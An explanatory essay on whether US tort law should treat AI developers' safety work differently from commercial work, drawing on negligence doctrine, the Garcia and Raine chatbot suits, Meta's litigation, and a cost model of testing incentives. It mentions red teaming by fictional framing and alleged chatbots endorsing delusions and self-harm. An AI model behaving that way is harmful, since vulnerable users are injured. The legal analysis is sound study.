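# Should liability law treat AI developers' safety work differently from their commercial work?

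## How liability law reaches an AI developer

Liability law determines when a person or company must pay for harm they cause. In the United States, most of it is tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which state judges have developed case by case and legislatures can amend. It applies to AI developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build large general-purpose models, much as it applies to carmakers and hospitals. These companies do safety work when they test their models for dangers, add protections and watch for misuse, and commercial work when they release models, license them and sell access. American tort law has no general rule that treats the two differently. Whether it could or should have one depends on what developers do and how a court would judge that conduct today.

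### One model, from training to sale

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, describes how a company typically builds a chatbot. In the first stage, pre-training, engineers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and rent computing power from a cloud provider. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's numerical settings (its weights) after each attempt. The resulting model predicts text well but does little else, so engineers train it further to make it useful. People, or increasingly other AI models, write examples of good answers for it to imitate, and engineers reinforce patterns of reasoning that lead to correct solutions. This further training is mostly meant to make the model more capable, but engineers use some of the same techniques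 to make it refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on making weapons.

The company's researchers then run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and what it tends to do. One might test whether the model could help a novice produce a pathogen, and another might measure how often it encourages distressed users to harm themselves. The company may also lend a copy to a trusted outside tester. The results help managers decide whether to release the model and with what protections. In red teaming, staff, outside specialists or other AI models try to make the chatbot misbehave, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as part of a fictional story. Suppose the red team finds that the chatbot sometimes agrees with a user's delusions in long conversations. Engineers respond with safeguards, such as more training on how to answer such users and an automated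 monitor that flags signs of distress. These safeguards help but are imperfect, and protections trained into a model can weaken as a conversation goes on.

AI developers have their own staff use a model before releasing it to customers, and sometimes instead of releasing it. The main purpose of this internal deployment is to speed up AI research, though developers also use their models to test and monitor other models.

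Most leading developers keep a model's weights private and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, cut off abusers and correct flaws. A developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it, but independent researchers can also study its inner workings, which API access rarely allows. A developer can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave one recent model to a limited group, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Once the chatbot is on sale, the company earns money from subscribers and from businesses that build on it, while automated systems and human reviewers keep looking for suspicious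 use.

### Negligence

Suppose the safeguards fail, and over several weeks the chatbot confirms a user's delusion that his brother is conspiring against him. The user attacks the brother, who sues the developer. According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing law. It makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) lists the elements of negligence as duty, breach, causation and injury. The brother must show that each is more likely than not.

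A duty of care is usually easy to establish for physical injury. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are customers. The duty is much narrower where the loss is purely financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan argues that, under existing doctrine, a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent would have no negligence claim against the developer. Judges also sometimes rule out a duty for policy reasons. For example, car dealers need not check that their customers hold a driving licence.

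The brother must next prove a breach, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Choi describes this standard as objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a common technique. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is too lax, but a developer need not adopt new research that is not yet established in practice. Much of the argument over breach is likely to be about safety work. For example, *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, was pending when Ramakrishnan wrote. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on mental health, and that the model had passed.

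Causation can be harder to prove. The brother must show that the developer's carelessness made the difference, not only that the chatbot contributed to the attack. If the developer tested too little, he has to persuade a jury that more testing would have led the company to withhold the model or add a protection that worked. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this burden when the evidence of carelessness is strong. The injury must also be of a foreseeable kind. A developer might argue that the model's behaviour was too unpredictable for that, but Choi finds the argument weak because the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls.

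Finally, a negligence claim requires an actual injury, ordinarily to someone's body or property. Risky conduct alone is not enough, so an alarming evaluation result creates no liability until an injury occurs.

None of these elements depends on whether the developer was testing or selling. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who are assessing a model and prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company may be liable for careless containment even though it has sold nothing.

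### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it was careful. Products liability is the best-known source of strict liability, though much of products liability has moved back towards negligence. It applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline fracture that makes a soda bottle explode, and the maker is liable however careful it was. A design defect lies in the blueprint itself. To identify one, most courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits, while others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a danger that is not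 obvious. The brother would probably have to allege a design defect, because the chatbot's readiness to endorse delusions is present across the whole product line.

Products liability requires a sale or other distribution, usually a commercial one, so it mostly does not apply to a model that has never left its developer. Sellers may also have to warn about dangers discovered after the sale, and Sharkey concludes that a developer's responsibility does not end with red-teaming a model before release.

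Tort law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and whether it is common. Building the most powerful models could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the worst accidents might be enormous. But courts are slow to add activities to this category, and they have generally declined to apply this rule to those who sell a dangerous thing rather than use it.

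Some scholars nevertheless want strict liability for advanced AI. Gabriel Weil contends that negligence claims fail when no known precaution would have prevented the harm, because a court cannot then identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a jury can find that releasing the model at all was careless. Ramakrishnan has the stronger doctrinal argument, since courts have held that a company can be negligent for marketing a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. It is still unknown whether juries would often reach that verdict about an AI model.

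### *Garcia* and the question of what a product is

Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Traditionally, a product was a physical thing and a service was something a person did, and software fits neither description well. In 2023, a federal judge in California held that certain design features of social media platforms counted as products. A state judge there held the same year that the platforms were not products, but let negligence claims against them go ahead.

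The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered the question for a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. According to her complaint, he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, and had exchanged messages with one of them moments before he died. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on a language model called LaMDA. The defendants moved to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case before trial even if everything in the complaint were true. They argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

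The judge let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a practitioners' guide from Chambers (2026), presents the decision as a sign that courts are extending their approach to social media to standalone AI systems. The precedent is modest, however, because a single trial judge made the ruling before any facts had been proved, other courts need not follow it, and news emerged in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle.

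Another part of the order matters more for safety work. Garcia alleged that Google employees had studied the dangers the company's models posed to users and that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects. Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the allegations about this research, if true, could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. A claim for aiding and abetting requires such knowledge, and the court allowed that claim to proceed.

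### Discovery and punitive damages

Plaintiffs usually learn what a company knew through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can obtain the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. In federal court, a party may demand anything relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to what is at stake, unless a privilege protects it. The most familiar privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's advice. The brother's lawyers would ask for the red-team report on delusions, the emails about it and the record of the decision to release the chatbot anyway.

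That report could help either side. The developer would offer it as proof that it had looked for problems and tried to fix them, and the brother would offer it as proof that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can increase what the company owes, because a jury that finds the conduct outrageous may award punitive damages on top of compensation. Reckless indifference to other people's safety can be enough for such an award, and so can consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk. Ramakrishnan notes that the report could still hurt the company under strict liability, since evidence of culpability could still lead to punitive damages.

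### Immunity, standards of conduct and evidence

A legislature that wanted to treat safety work differently could change whether an injured person may sue, how careful the developer has to be, or what the jury may see. Immunity bars a claim even if the defendant was at fault. A statute could, for example, forbid suits over injuries that occur during red teaming. A change in the standard of conduct still allows the claim but alters what the plaintiff must prove. For example, a rule could make developers liable for their evaluations only if they failed to use even slight care, which lawyers call gross negligence. A rule of evidence could stop the brother's lawyers from showing the jury the red-team report, while leaving the claim and the standard of conduct unchanged.

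The choice matters a good deal to the injured person. Immunity can end a case before discovery starts, so he recovers nothing and the company's documents stay private. Under a gross negligence rule, he may still get the documents, but he has to prove more than ordinary negligence. If the law excludes only the report from evidence, he can try to win with the chat logs and other proof.

US law already uses such devices in other areas. Choi's examples are Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from many claims over what their users post, and medical malpractice law, which judges doctors by the customs of their profession.

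As of December 2026, general tort law still governs AI developers. None of the enacted statutes that Ramakrishnan surveys makes a general distinction between safety and commercial work. One California law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. California and New York have also passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Legislators have proposed further liability rules, including a federal bill modeled on products liability.

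## Does liability discourage developers from looking for dangers?

The main argument for treating safety work differently is that ordinary liability can leave a company worse off for having studied its own product. Ramakrishnan applies this argument to AI developers. A test that finds a danger leaves a record, which plaintiffs can use to help prove that the model caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that it knew can expose the company to punitive damages. A company that cares only about its own costs may therefore test less, leave worrying results uninvestigated, or keep them secret. That would be a serious loss, because society depends heavily on developers to find out how dangerous their models are.

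Liability can discourage a developer from looking for dangers, but so can the risk that bad findings will hurt its reputation or attract unwanted scrutiny. Those risks would remain even if nobody could sue, so the case for changing liability law depends on how much the threat of lawsuits adds to them.

### Toxic chemicals

Legal scholars made this argument about chemicals in the 1990s. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce, and she blamed tort law for part of the gap. Someone exposed to a toxic chemical may develop cancer decades later, and many other things can cause the same cancer. To win a lawsuit, that person needs research showing that the chemical can cause the disease, which few plaintiffs have the time or money to produce. By 1987 the federal government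 had tested only 308 substances for cancer in animals, and each study took six to eight years. That leaves the research to the manufacturer, which will usually escape liability if it does none and may give plaintiffs the proof they need if it does some. Wagner calls these two effects "immunity for ignorance" and "penalty for knowledge".

Some states do reward good research. Under the state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer is not liable for a danger that the best science of the time could not have revealed. Wagner considers the defence too unreliable to change a manufacturer's calculation. Plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, and some states reject the defence. Even in a state that accepts it, a jury may decide that the testing was slightly inadequate, and the company's own adverse findings then become evidence against it.

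Margaret Berger took a similar view of the incentives in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). General causation is the question of whether a substance can cause a disease at all, not whether it made a particular plaintiff ill. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, she explains how a company acting sensibly in its own interest can decide against testing its products and publishing the results.

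The 80% figure fits this theory, but it does not show how much of the gap liability explains. Testing costs money, and Wagner also blames market failures and weak regulation. She cites National Research Council figures showing that enough data existed for at least a partial hazard assessment of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, against about 10% of unregulated chemicals. People can sue the makers of drugs and pesticides too, so the risk of lawsuits did not stop companies from testing when regulators required it. The figures cannot show how much the makers of unregulated chemicals would have tested if nobody could have sued them. Richard Pierce, a law professor who criticizes Wagner's proposals, accepts in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* that she documents the deterrent well. He adds that its effect on society could be substantial but that nobody can know its size.

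Regulators can create the same incentive. A manufacturer that voluntarily reported a worrying result to the Environmental Protection Agency could expect the agency to demand more tests or limits on sales, while one that had never looked had nothing to report. Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws penalise companies with additional regulation when they assess the harms they cause. Protecting companies from lawsuits would leave that penalty in place.

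### Chat logs and test reports

Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear long after exposure, because people can usually prove the cause of an immediate injury without the manufacturer's research. The cause of many chatbot injuries is similarly easy to prove. If a chatbot endorses a user's delusion and he attacks his brother, the chat logs will show what it told him. The brother's experts can also try similar prompts on the model if it is still available, which it may not be. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) describes a suit over the death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who took a fatal combination of drugs and alcohol. OpenAI responded that his conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available.

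In cases like these, an internal test report does little to prove causation, though it can be strong evidence of what the company knew. Cyberattacks are more like Wagner's chemicals, because the victims may not know which model the attacker used, especially if the developer published the weights and has no logs of the model's use. A developer's own finding that its model could carry out such an attack might then be one of the few pieces of evidence connecting the model to the attack.

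### Testing as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

The same records can protect a developer. The family of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Adam's father repeated the charge about the shortened testing before a Senate committee and accused the company of putting speed and market share ahead of young people's safety (Raine, 2025).

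In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI relied on its testing and cited its published safety scorecard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company also argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT and worked around its safeguards, and that the model had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. OpenAI also alleged that he had a pre-existing mental illness, which is relevant to causation.

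This reliance on testing seems to be typical. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. In every case the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is a hard claim to make without having run any tests. An essay in Lawfare, an online legal publication, argues more broadly that the prospect of losing in court can push AI companies towards more effective safety practices.

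Plaintiffs can also fault a developer for skipping tests. Several other suits against OpenAI repeat the allegation about GPT-4o. One adds that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut the testing short and still approved the release through a safety board the two companies shared. Nelson's parents accuse OpenAI of skipping tests that the model needed. In February 2026 the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) lists inadequate safety testing among the plaintiffs' main allegations. The lawyers' motion described eight of the cases, five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F* (2026).

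Not knowing about a danger is no defence in law, because a careful developer would have looked for it. But a developer can still benefit from not looking, because it is hard to prove what a missing test would have found.

Courts have sometimes helped plaintiffs overcome this obstacle. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and by the time his shipmates missed him, nobody had seen him for over five hours. The captain did not try to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. If courts applied this rule to a skipped evaluation, the brother could get his case to a jury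 without showing what the evaluation would have found. Ramakrishnan notes that Calabresi's version of the rule may be unusually favorable to plaintiffs, so a developer could still hope that skipping the evaluation would protect it from liability.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows when a company would rather not look for dangers. Suppose a developer's model has a particular flaw with probability 0.2, and the developer can pay $2 million for a test that would always detect it correctly. Left in place, the flaw would cause $100 million of harm with probability 0.5. Fixing it would cost $30 million. If the company ran no test, the victims would win in court with probability 0.3. If the company knew about the flaw and released the model anyway, they would win with probability 0.9 and the court would double their damages.

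The company has three options:

- If it does not test, it can expect to pay 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $3 million.
- If it tests and fixes any flaw, it pays $2 million for the test and can expect to pay 0.2 × $30 million for repairs, or $8 million in all.
- If it tests and ships the model unfixed, it pays $2 million for the test and can expect to pay 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $200 million in damages, or $20 million in all.

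Testing and fixing would cost $8 million, and the expected harm without the test is $10 million (0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million), so society would be better off if the company tested. The company does not test because it expects to pay for only $3 million of that harm.

Stopping victims from using the findings in court, as an evidentiary privilege might, is a natural response, but it does not lead the company to test and can discourage it from fixing a flaw it already knows about. Suppose that a company with hidden findings faces the same odds and the same damages as a company that never tested. Testing and shipping the model unfixed now costs $5 million instead of $20 million, but not testing still costs $3 million, so the company does not test. Now suppose it has already run the test for some other reason and found the flaw. Under the original rules, it would pay $30 million to fix the flaw,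 because leaving it in would cost an expected $90 million in damages. With the findings hidden, it expects to pay only $15 million in damages, so it prefers not to fix the flaw.

Now suppose the victims still have access to the findings but win with probability 0.9 even when the company ran no test. Not testing then costs $9 million, and testing and fixing becomes the cheapest choice.

| The company's choice | Original rules | Findings hidden from court | Victims usually win if there was no test |
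|---|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $3m | $3m | $9m |
| Test and fix any flaw | $8m | $8m | $8m |
| Test and ship unfixed | $20m | $5m | $20m |

With these numbers, the company avoids the test because a bad result would commit it to an expensive repair, whereas staying ignorant is cheap. The doubled damages are not what deters it, since it would fix any flaw it found and so never pay them. Hiding the findings does not solve this problem, because a company that tests and ignores the result then pays exactly what an ignorant company pays, plus the price of the test.

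The example understates the case for protection because it assumes a perfect fix, and safeguards on AI models usually reduce a danger without removing it. Suppose that the $30 million repair only halves the chance of harm, and that a jury treats the remaining harm as something the company knowingly allowed. Testing and fixing would then cost $17 million. Hiding the findings would reduce that to $9.5 million, a real benefit to a company that has tried to do the right thing. Not testing would still be cheaper, at $3 million, but a company with other reasons to test might now go ahead. However, a jury might think better of a company that had spent $30 million on safety, and the record would then help the company.

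The cost of the repair also matters. If fixing the flaw cost less than $5 million, testing would be the company's cheapest choice even under the original rules. Some problems in AI models may be cheap to fix, for example with a little more training or an extra filter, while others might require the company to delay or cancel a release. Liability is most likely to discourage tests whose results could stop a profitable launch.

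### Why strict liability might not help

Holding developers liable whether or not they were careless would also make ignorance more expensive. In the example, if every victim won, not testing would cost the company $10 million, so it would test.

Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would work so well. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused their injury. Even if their probability of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.6, not testing would cost $6 million and would still be the cheapest choice. Evidence of causation would also become more dangerous to the company, because a plaintiff would need little else.

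His example is the choice between publishing a model's weights and offering access through an API. If a criminal uses published weights for a cyberattack, there may be nothing to trace the attack to that model, whereas an API can log what its users do. The developer therefore has a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Unlike strict liability, negligence law counters this incentive, because a jury could find that publishing the weights without a good reason was itself careless.

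Proof that the company knew of the danger would also remain costly, because it creates a risk of punitive damages and tends to make juries award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would have a serious drawback, since paying only for other losses can give companies too little reason to take care.

These are good reasons to think that strict liability would only partly solve the problem, but they are weaker where causation is easy to prove. For example, if the victim has a full transcript of the conversations, strict liability could make an untested chatbot much more expensive for its developer. Ramakrishnan himself accepts that the perverse incentive is worse in one respect under negligence.

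### Making ignorance expensive

Berger and Wagner wanted to go further and change what plaintiffs must prove. As Pierce describes Berger's proposal, a plaintiff would have to show exposure to a substance, an injury that it might have caused, and a negligent failure to test it or to warn of its effects. The company could then avoid liability only by proving that the substance had not caused the injury. Wagner's proposal is similar, but she would also give immunity to manufacturers that had run comprehensive tests and found their product safe. She keeps to this general approach in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), which argues that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have chosen not to know. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider penalties for AI developers that fail to investigate.

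Pierce objects that courts would have to decide how much testing is enough, and he expects them to do it badly. In 1998, when he wrote, the cheapest useful toxicity test cost less than $10,000, while the tests required under the main federal chemicals statute might cost $300,000 to $700,000. He put the average cost of winning approval for a new drug at $231 million. Many courts had held that a company could follow the government's protocol for drugs and still not have tested enough. Pierce imagines a man with cancer who drank orange juice and coffee every morning. Both contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals, so under either proposal the companies that sold them would probably have to compensate him unless a court approved of their testing. Pierce predicts that many useful products would become more expensive or disappear.

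His objection applies to AI, perhaps with more force, because researchers are still working out how to measure many of the risks of AI models, while toxicologists had established tests to choose from. The objection is weaker against a rule like Calabresi's, under which the plaintiff must first prove that the company was careless and the jury can still find that a further test would have made no difference.

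### Meta's research on young users

The best recent evidence of how a company behaves under this pressure comes from lawsuits over social media. School districts, state governments and individual users have sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and have obtained many of its internal documents through discovery.

One set concerns a 2020 study called Project Mercury, described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta shut the research down because of this result. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reported the reply of Meta's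 spokesman, who said the company had stopped because the method was flawed. In a longer statement quoted by Legal Reader, he said the study was a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, people's tendency to feel the improvement they expect, and that it had failed.

Even if the school districts are right, the episode is weak evidence about the effects of liability. The large federal litigation over teenagers and social media was under way by October 2022, two years after the study, and Meta could have wanted to avoid bad publicity whether or not anyone sued.

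A ruling in the District of Columbia's consumer protection suit against Meta bears more directly on the argument. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams considered whether Meta could withhold four internal documents as confidential legal communications. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal litigation had begun. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Meta's researchers discussed advice from company lawyers to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were especially vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. They also discussed the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

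The judge ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes confidentiality when a client seeks legal advice in order to commit a crime or fraud. She read the exception to include similar misconduct. She found only probable cause to believe that Meta had done this, and said she was not deciding whether it had. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate" discussions between lawyers and their client, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

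Judges have disagreed about how to treat such material. Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, reports that a federal judge in California declined to apply the crime-fraud exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Judge Williams's order, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had urged the court to overturn it. The court held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable" error and did not endorse her reasoning.

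The four documents are good evidence that lawsuits can affect research inside a large technology company. Meta did not dispute their accuracy, and they cite litigation risk as the reason for the advice. But they come from one company that was already in court, and the plaintiffs selected them from a much larger collection. They show lawyers trying to limit and edit research the company was still doing, which is different from a company deciding never to look. The attempt also backfired in Washington, where the lawyers' advice itself became evidence.

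The trials of 2026 confirmed that internal documents help plaintiffs. In Los Angeles, a young woman known as K.G.M. showed the jury documents in which executives at Meta and YouTube discussed the addictive effects of their products on children. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, the jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms, though not unanimously. Another company's lawyers could easily conclude that having no such documents is safer.

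Meta might still have been found liable if it had done no internal research, however. In New Mexico, where a separate jury found against the company that spring, academics supplied some of the evidence. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) credits research by an affiliated centre and one of its own directors.

None of this evidence concerns an AI developer's evaluations. The family in *Raine* alleges a different cause of poor testing, saying that OpenAI cut its tests short to launch before Google. If that is true, protecting test results from lawsuits would not have removed the pressure to hurry.

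### How much society depends on developers

The last step in the argument is that nobody else can find out what the developers choose not to learn. Ramakrishnan gives several reasons for this. The leading expertise and the most advanced models are concentrated in a few companies, and scientists do not yet understand some of the gravest risks, such as a model evading human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Independent testers rely on developers to give them access voluntarily, which gives the testers a reason not to offend the developers. Many testers have also worked for the companies they now examine, and some may still own shares in them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues add in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their testing for outsiders to verify their safety claims or establish who should be liable when something goes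 wrong.

Society depends most on a developer's own tests when outsiders cannot test the model. Once a chatbot is on sale, academics, journalists and plaintiffs' experts can probe it, much as outside researchers studied Meta's platforms. They cannot probe a model that the company is still training or that only its own staff use. If such a model causes harm, the developer's tests may be almost the only evidence of what went wrong. Discouraging those tests would therefore be especially harmful to society, but so would hiding their results from the people the model injured.

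In other industries, federal agencies partly offset the incentive to stay ignorant, because they can require tests or investigate hazards in chemicals, cars and consumer goods. Ramakrishnan argues that AI has no comparable regime, although the California and New York laws on safety frameworks go some way towards one. He thinks no change to the liability rules is likely to be enough, and he does not conclude that developers need protection from lawsuits. He thinks the law should require developers of the most advanced models to investigate those models' risks, and should empower independent experts or officials to check the work. A developer under such a duty could still choose weak tests, so the duty's effect would depend heavily on how well the people checking the work understood the models.

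## What could count as safety work

A law that requires or protects safety work has to define it. This is hard because developers do a lot of work that serves both safety and commerce. For example, a red-team exercise can uncover a dangerous flaw and also help managers decide when to start selling the product.

A legislature or court could classify an activity by who did it, why they did it, what kind of act it was, or when it happened. It could also start from the injury and ask which of the developer's acts caused it. Courts already use tests like these to sort the acts of governments and charities.

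### Five possible tests

An identity test would count work as safety work if a safety team or an outside evaluator did it. A safety team might be a unit whose main job is to find and reduce dangers and whose staff earn no bonus for launching a product on time. An outside evaluator might be an organisation that has no financial stake in the developer and chooses its own methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for stricter conditions for the auditors of AI companies, including a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor.

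The in-house half of this test would be hard to apply. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies' research teams have become tightly integrated with their product teams. The same engineer might work on a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and on its speed on the same day.

A purpose test would classify work by why the developer did it, and it has three versions. A sole-purpose rule would exclude work done with any commercial aim. A primary-purpose rule would require safety to be the main reason, and a court could ask whether the company would have done the same work without any commercial benefit. A partial-purpose rule would require only that safety was one genuine reason.

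California's legislature has drafted two of these versions. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have restricted the use of certain dangerous models for purposes "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance, according to LegiPlex's summary. SB 53, the state's current law on safety frameworks, has a looser rule. In the text on Counsel Stack, a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to someone "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. Suppose a developer lends a model to a bank, which looks for flaws in it and also considers buying it. The loan would probably fail an "exclusively" rule because of the bank's interest in buying, but it could still pass a "primary purpose" rule.

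But neither phrase separates safety work from commercial work. Both cover building a model as well as evaluating it, so they could include a contractor who helped make the model more profitable. SB 53's definition also does not determine who pays for an injury.

Motive already affects whether products liability applies in borderline cases. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that publishes a model's weights for free. If it does so to increase demand for something else it sells, a court could arguably treat the publication as a commercial distribution and apply products liability. Without that motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply, though negligence does.

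An activity test would classify work by whether it appears on a list, regardless of motive. The list might include running an evaluation, red teaming, monitoring for misuse, and adding or repairing a safeguard. It would exclude releasing, selling, licensing and advertising a model, along with the decision to do any of these things. The test's scope would depend on how broadly the legislature writes the list. To sort research papers, Strauss and colleagues counted any work that reduces harm or makes models "more reliable or safer". By that definition, 383 of the 2,157 generative AI papers they collected from five large companies were about safety and reliability. Customers pay for reliability, so a statute with the same wording would cover a good deal of ordinary product engineering.

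A timing test would cover work done before release. The statute would have to define release, because a developer may give a model to selected customers months before everyone else. Release could mean the first time anyone outside the company, other than an evaluator, can use the model, or the day it becomes generally available. Developers also keep updating models after release, so unless the test applied to each version separately, all later repairs would be unprotected.

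Under a causation test, a court would ask whether the plaintiff would still have been injured if the developer had done only the safety work and had never supplied the model or made money from it. The test would protect a developer if a worm escaped from its test environment, but not if a chatbot it sold endorsed a man's delusion and he attacked his brother. A developer that skipped an evaluation would also get no protection, because the injury came from the model it sold. A court would still need another test, probably a list of activities, to decide which acts were safety work.

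### Six activities

The tests classify the same work differently, as with a red-team exercise used to set a launch date. The findings may protect the public, but managers also need them to plan the launch. An activity test can separate the exercise from the launch decision, whereas a purpose test has to classify the exercise as a whole.

Training is harder to classify. Teaching a chatbot not to endorse delusions makes it both less harmful and easier to sell, and the engineers who do this may also train it to write better code. Some training has a clearer purpose because it works against the company's commercial interests. Ramakrishnan gives the example of training a model so that nobody can use it to cause a pandemic, which would also make it less useful to legitimate biologists. If a company does this anyway, a court can more easily believe safety was its main reason.

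Evaluations of hacking or biological capability can serve a safety purpose, but their results can also attract customers. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page describing and pricing its most capable model for security and biology, lists scores of 89.6% on a test of rediscovering software vulnerabilities and 85.1% on a test of designing proteins. A high score on the vulnerability test would concern a safety team, but it would also give a company a reason to buy the model to find flaws in its own software.

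Live monitoring of users has become a point of competition. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days because some misuse is visible only over time and across several accounts. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept, so Anthropic worked with them on an alternative. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the logs can now stay in the customer's own cloud storage, and that any alert goes to the customer without anyone at Anthropic reading it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been testing a rival system that detects patterns of misuse without giving the company access to customers'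 prompts. An identity test, based on who does the work, fits these arrangements badly because the person who reviews an alert may work for the customer.

A developer can also sell a safety filter, separately or as part of a model. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted customers, while Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. These safeguards reduce the danger and also let the company sell to a much larger market.

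The table shows whether these five activities, and a limited release of a dangerous model to defenders, would count as safety work under each test. The entries for the red-team exercise and the evaluation apply if a safety team runs them.

| Activity | Who did it | Why | Kind of act | When | Which act caused the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise that decides a launch date | Yes | Partial: yes. Primary: probably. Sole: no | Exercise yes, launch decision no | Yes | Only if the exercise itself injures someone |
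| Training that makes a model less harmful and easier to sell | Often no | Partial: yes. Primary: unclear. Sole: no | Only if the list includes training | Yes, before release | Very rarely |
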